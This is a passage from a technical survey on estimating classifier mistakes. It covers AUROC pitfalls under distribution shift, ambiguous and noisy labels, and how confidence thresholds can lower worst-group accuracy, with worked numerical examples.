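Suppose a network correctly classifies 95% of 1,000 familiar test pictures and 80% of 1,000 test pictures from a new source. A score that perfectly separates the two sources has an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar pictures but only 0.67 for detecting mistakes. If it is used to flag every picture from the new source, 800 of the 1,000 flagged pictures will be ones the network classified correctly.

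Pattern densities, boxes and distances to the whole training set are the most vulnerable to this failure. Shin and Kim explain that natural shifts change the features of different classes in different ways, which makes a score that ignores the predicted class unreliable. But comparing classes is not enough to prevent large losses in AUROC. The variant of the Mahalanobis score that subtracts the distance to the average of all training pictures matched or beat the MSP's AUROC in only 15 of 385 comparisons, and its AUROC was 0.438 lower in the worst case. The Trust Score's largest loss was 0.133.

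CANARY avoided such losses by giving most of the weight to confidence, but that weighting also makes it miss mistakes that look typical. Someone who prefers a more sensitive score could label a sample of the flagged pictures to find out how many are mistakes.

### Labels that the input does not determine

Some inputs have no single correct label, so their realised gap depends partly on chance. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the input is a number x, label 1 has a true probability of 1 − |x|/2, and the classifier gives it a probability of 1 − x²/4. At x = 1, the true probability is 0.5 and the classifier's is 0.75. The loss is 0.29 if the label is 1 and 1.39 if it isn't. The best estimate under squared error is the average, 0.84, which is off by 0.55 whichever label occurs.

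No activation can improve on this, because nothing about the input determines the label. The error affects every estimator, but it shrinks when averaged over many inputs. For 100 inputs like this one, the average loss will typically be within about 0.05 of 0.84. The error would disappear if the classifier gave label 1 its correct probability of 0.5, because the loss would then be the same for either label.

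Wrong test labels make a good estimator look worse than it is. Suppose a network really misclassifies 500 of 10,000 pictures, and a score ranks these mistakes with an AUROC of 0.93. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, about 95 correct predictions will count as mistakes. These should score about the same as other correct predictions, so their AUROC is about 0.5, and the measured AUROC over all the counted mistakes drops to about 0.86. Wrong training labels can also weaken the correlation between DPS and the gap.

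Checking the labels of the most confident "mistakes" by hand can correct the evaluation. For ambiguous inputs, labels from several people would show how much they disagree, and one could then compare the estimates with the expected gap instead of the realised one.

### Groups for which confidence works backwards

An estimator may work well on average and fail for a particular group of people or inputs. Jones and colleagues studied this on five datasets where a label usually occurs with an irrelevant attribute. In one, the task is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. They formed a group for each combination of label and attribute, such as landbirds in front of water. They then measured each group's accuracy on predictions above a confidence threshold as they raised the threshold.

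Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy often didn't benefit:

| Task | Irrelevant attribute | Accuracy of the worst group as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | gender | falls |
| Waterbird or landbird | background | rises and falls |
| Fluid around the lungs | medical devices | rises and falls |
| Toxic online comments | mention of Christianity | rises and falls |
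| Whether one sentence implies another | negation words | rises slowly |

On the last task, accepting only the more confident half of all predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst. On the hair-colour task, the network's more confident predictions for the worst group were wrong more often than its less confident ones. Averaging over repeated runs with dropout gave similar results.

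Jones and colleagues explain this with a signed confidence, which is positive for correct predictions and negative for mistakes. Its size is half the log-odds the network gives its predicted class, so a size of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. They prove that if the signed confidence has a symmetric distribution of a common kind, such as a normal distribution, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and decreases it if it starts below.

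For example, suppose 90% of inputs belong to a group whose signed confidence has a mean of 1.5, and the rest to a group with a mean of −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Accepting only predictions with a probability above 0.88 raises the overall accuracy from 87% to 95%. In the large group it rises from 93% to 99%, but in the small group it falls from 31% to 18%. This fall can't be seen from the overall accuracy, even though the small group now accounts for about 85% of the mistakes among the accepted predictions.

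As a remedy, Jones and colleagues tested group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It made accuracy more similar across groups, and the worst group's accuracy then rose with the threshold on every dataset. But it requires knowing each training example's group, and it produces a new classifier instead of a better estimate for the old one.

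Activations may help find groups that nobody has named, as in the grouping-loss study by Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, but this requires labelled examples. Shin and Kim report a warning sign that is easier to obtain. After they removed the main directions of variation, classes whose features varied more tended to have higher error rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64. This can suggest which classes to check first, but it can't find a poorly classified group within a class.

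Labels from the wrong group are much less useful. Garg and colleagues fitted a line to correct the difference-of-confidences method, using labelled pictures of familiar animal subtypes. On new subtypes, the correction reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 24 to 13 percentage points, but ATC had an error of only 10 points without those labels.
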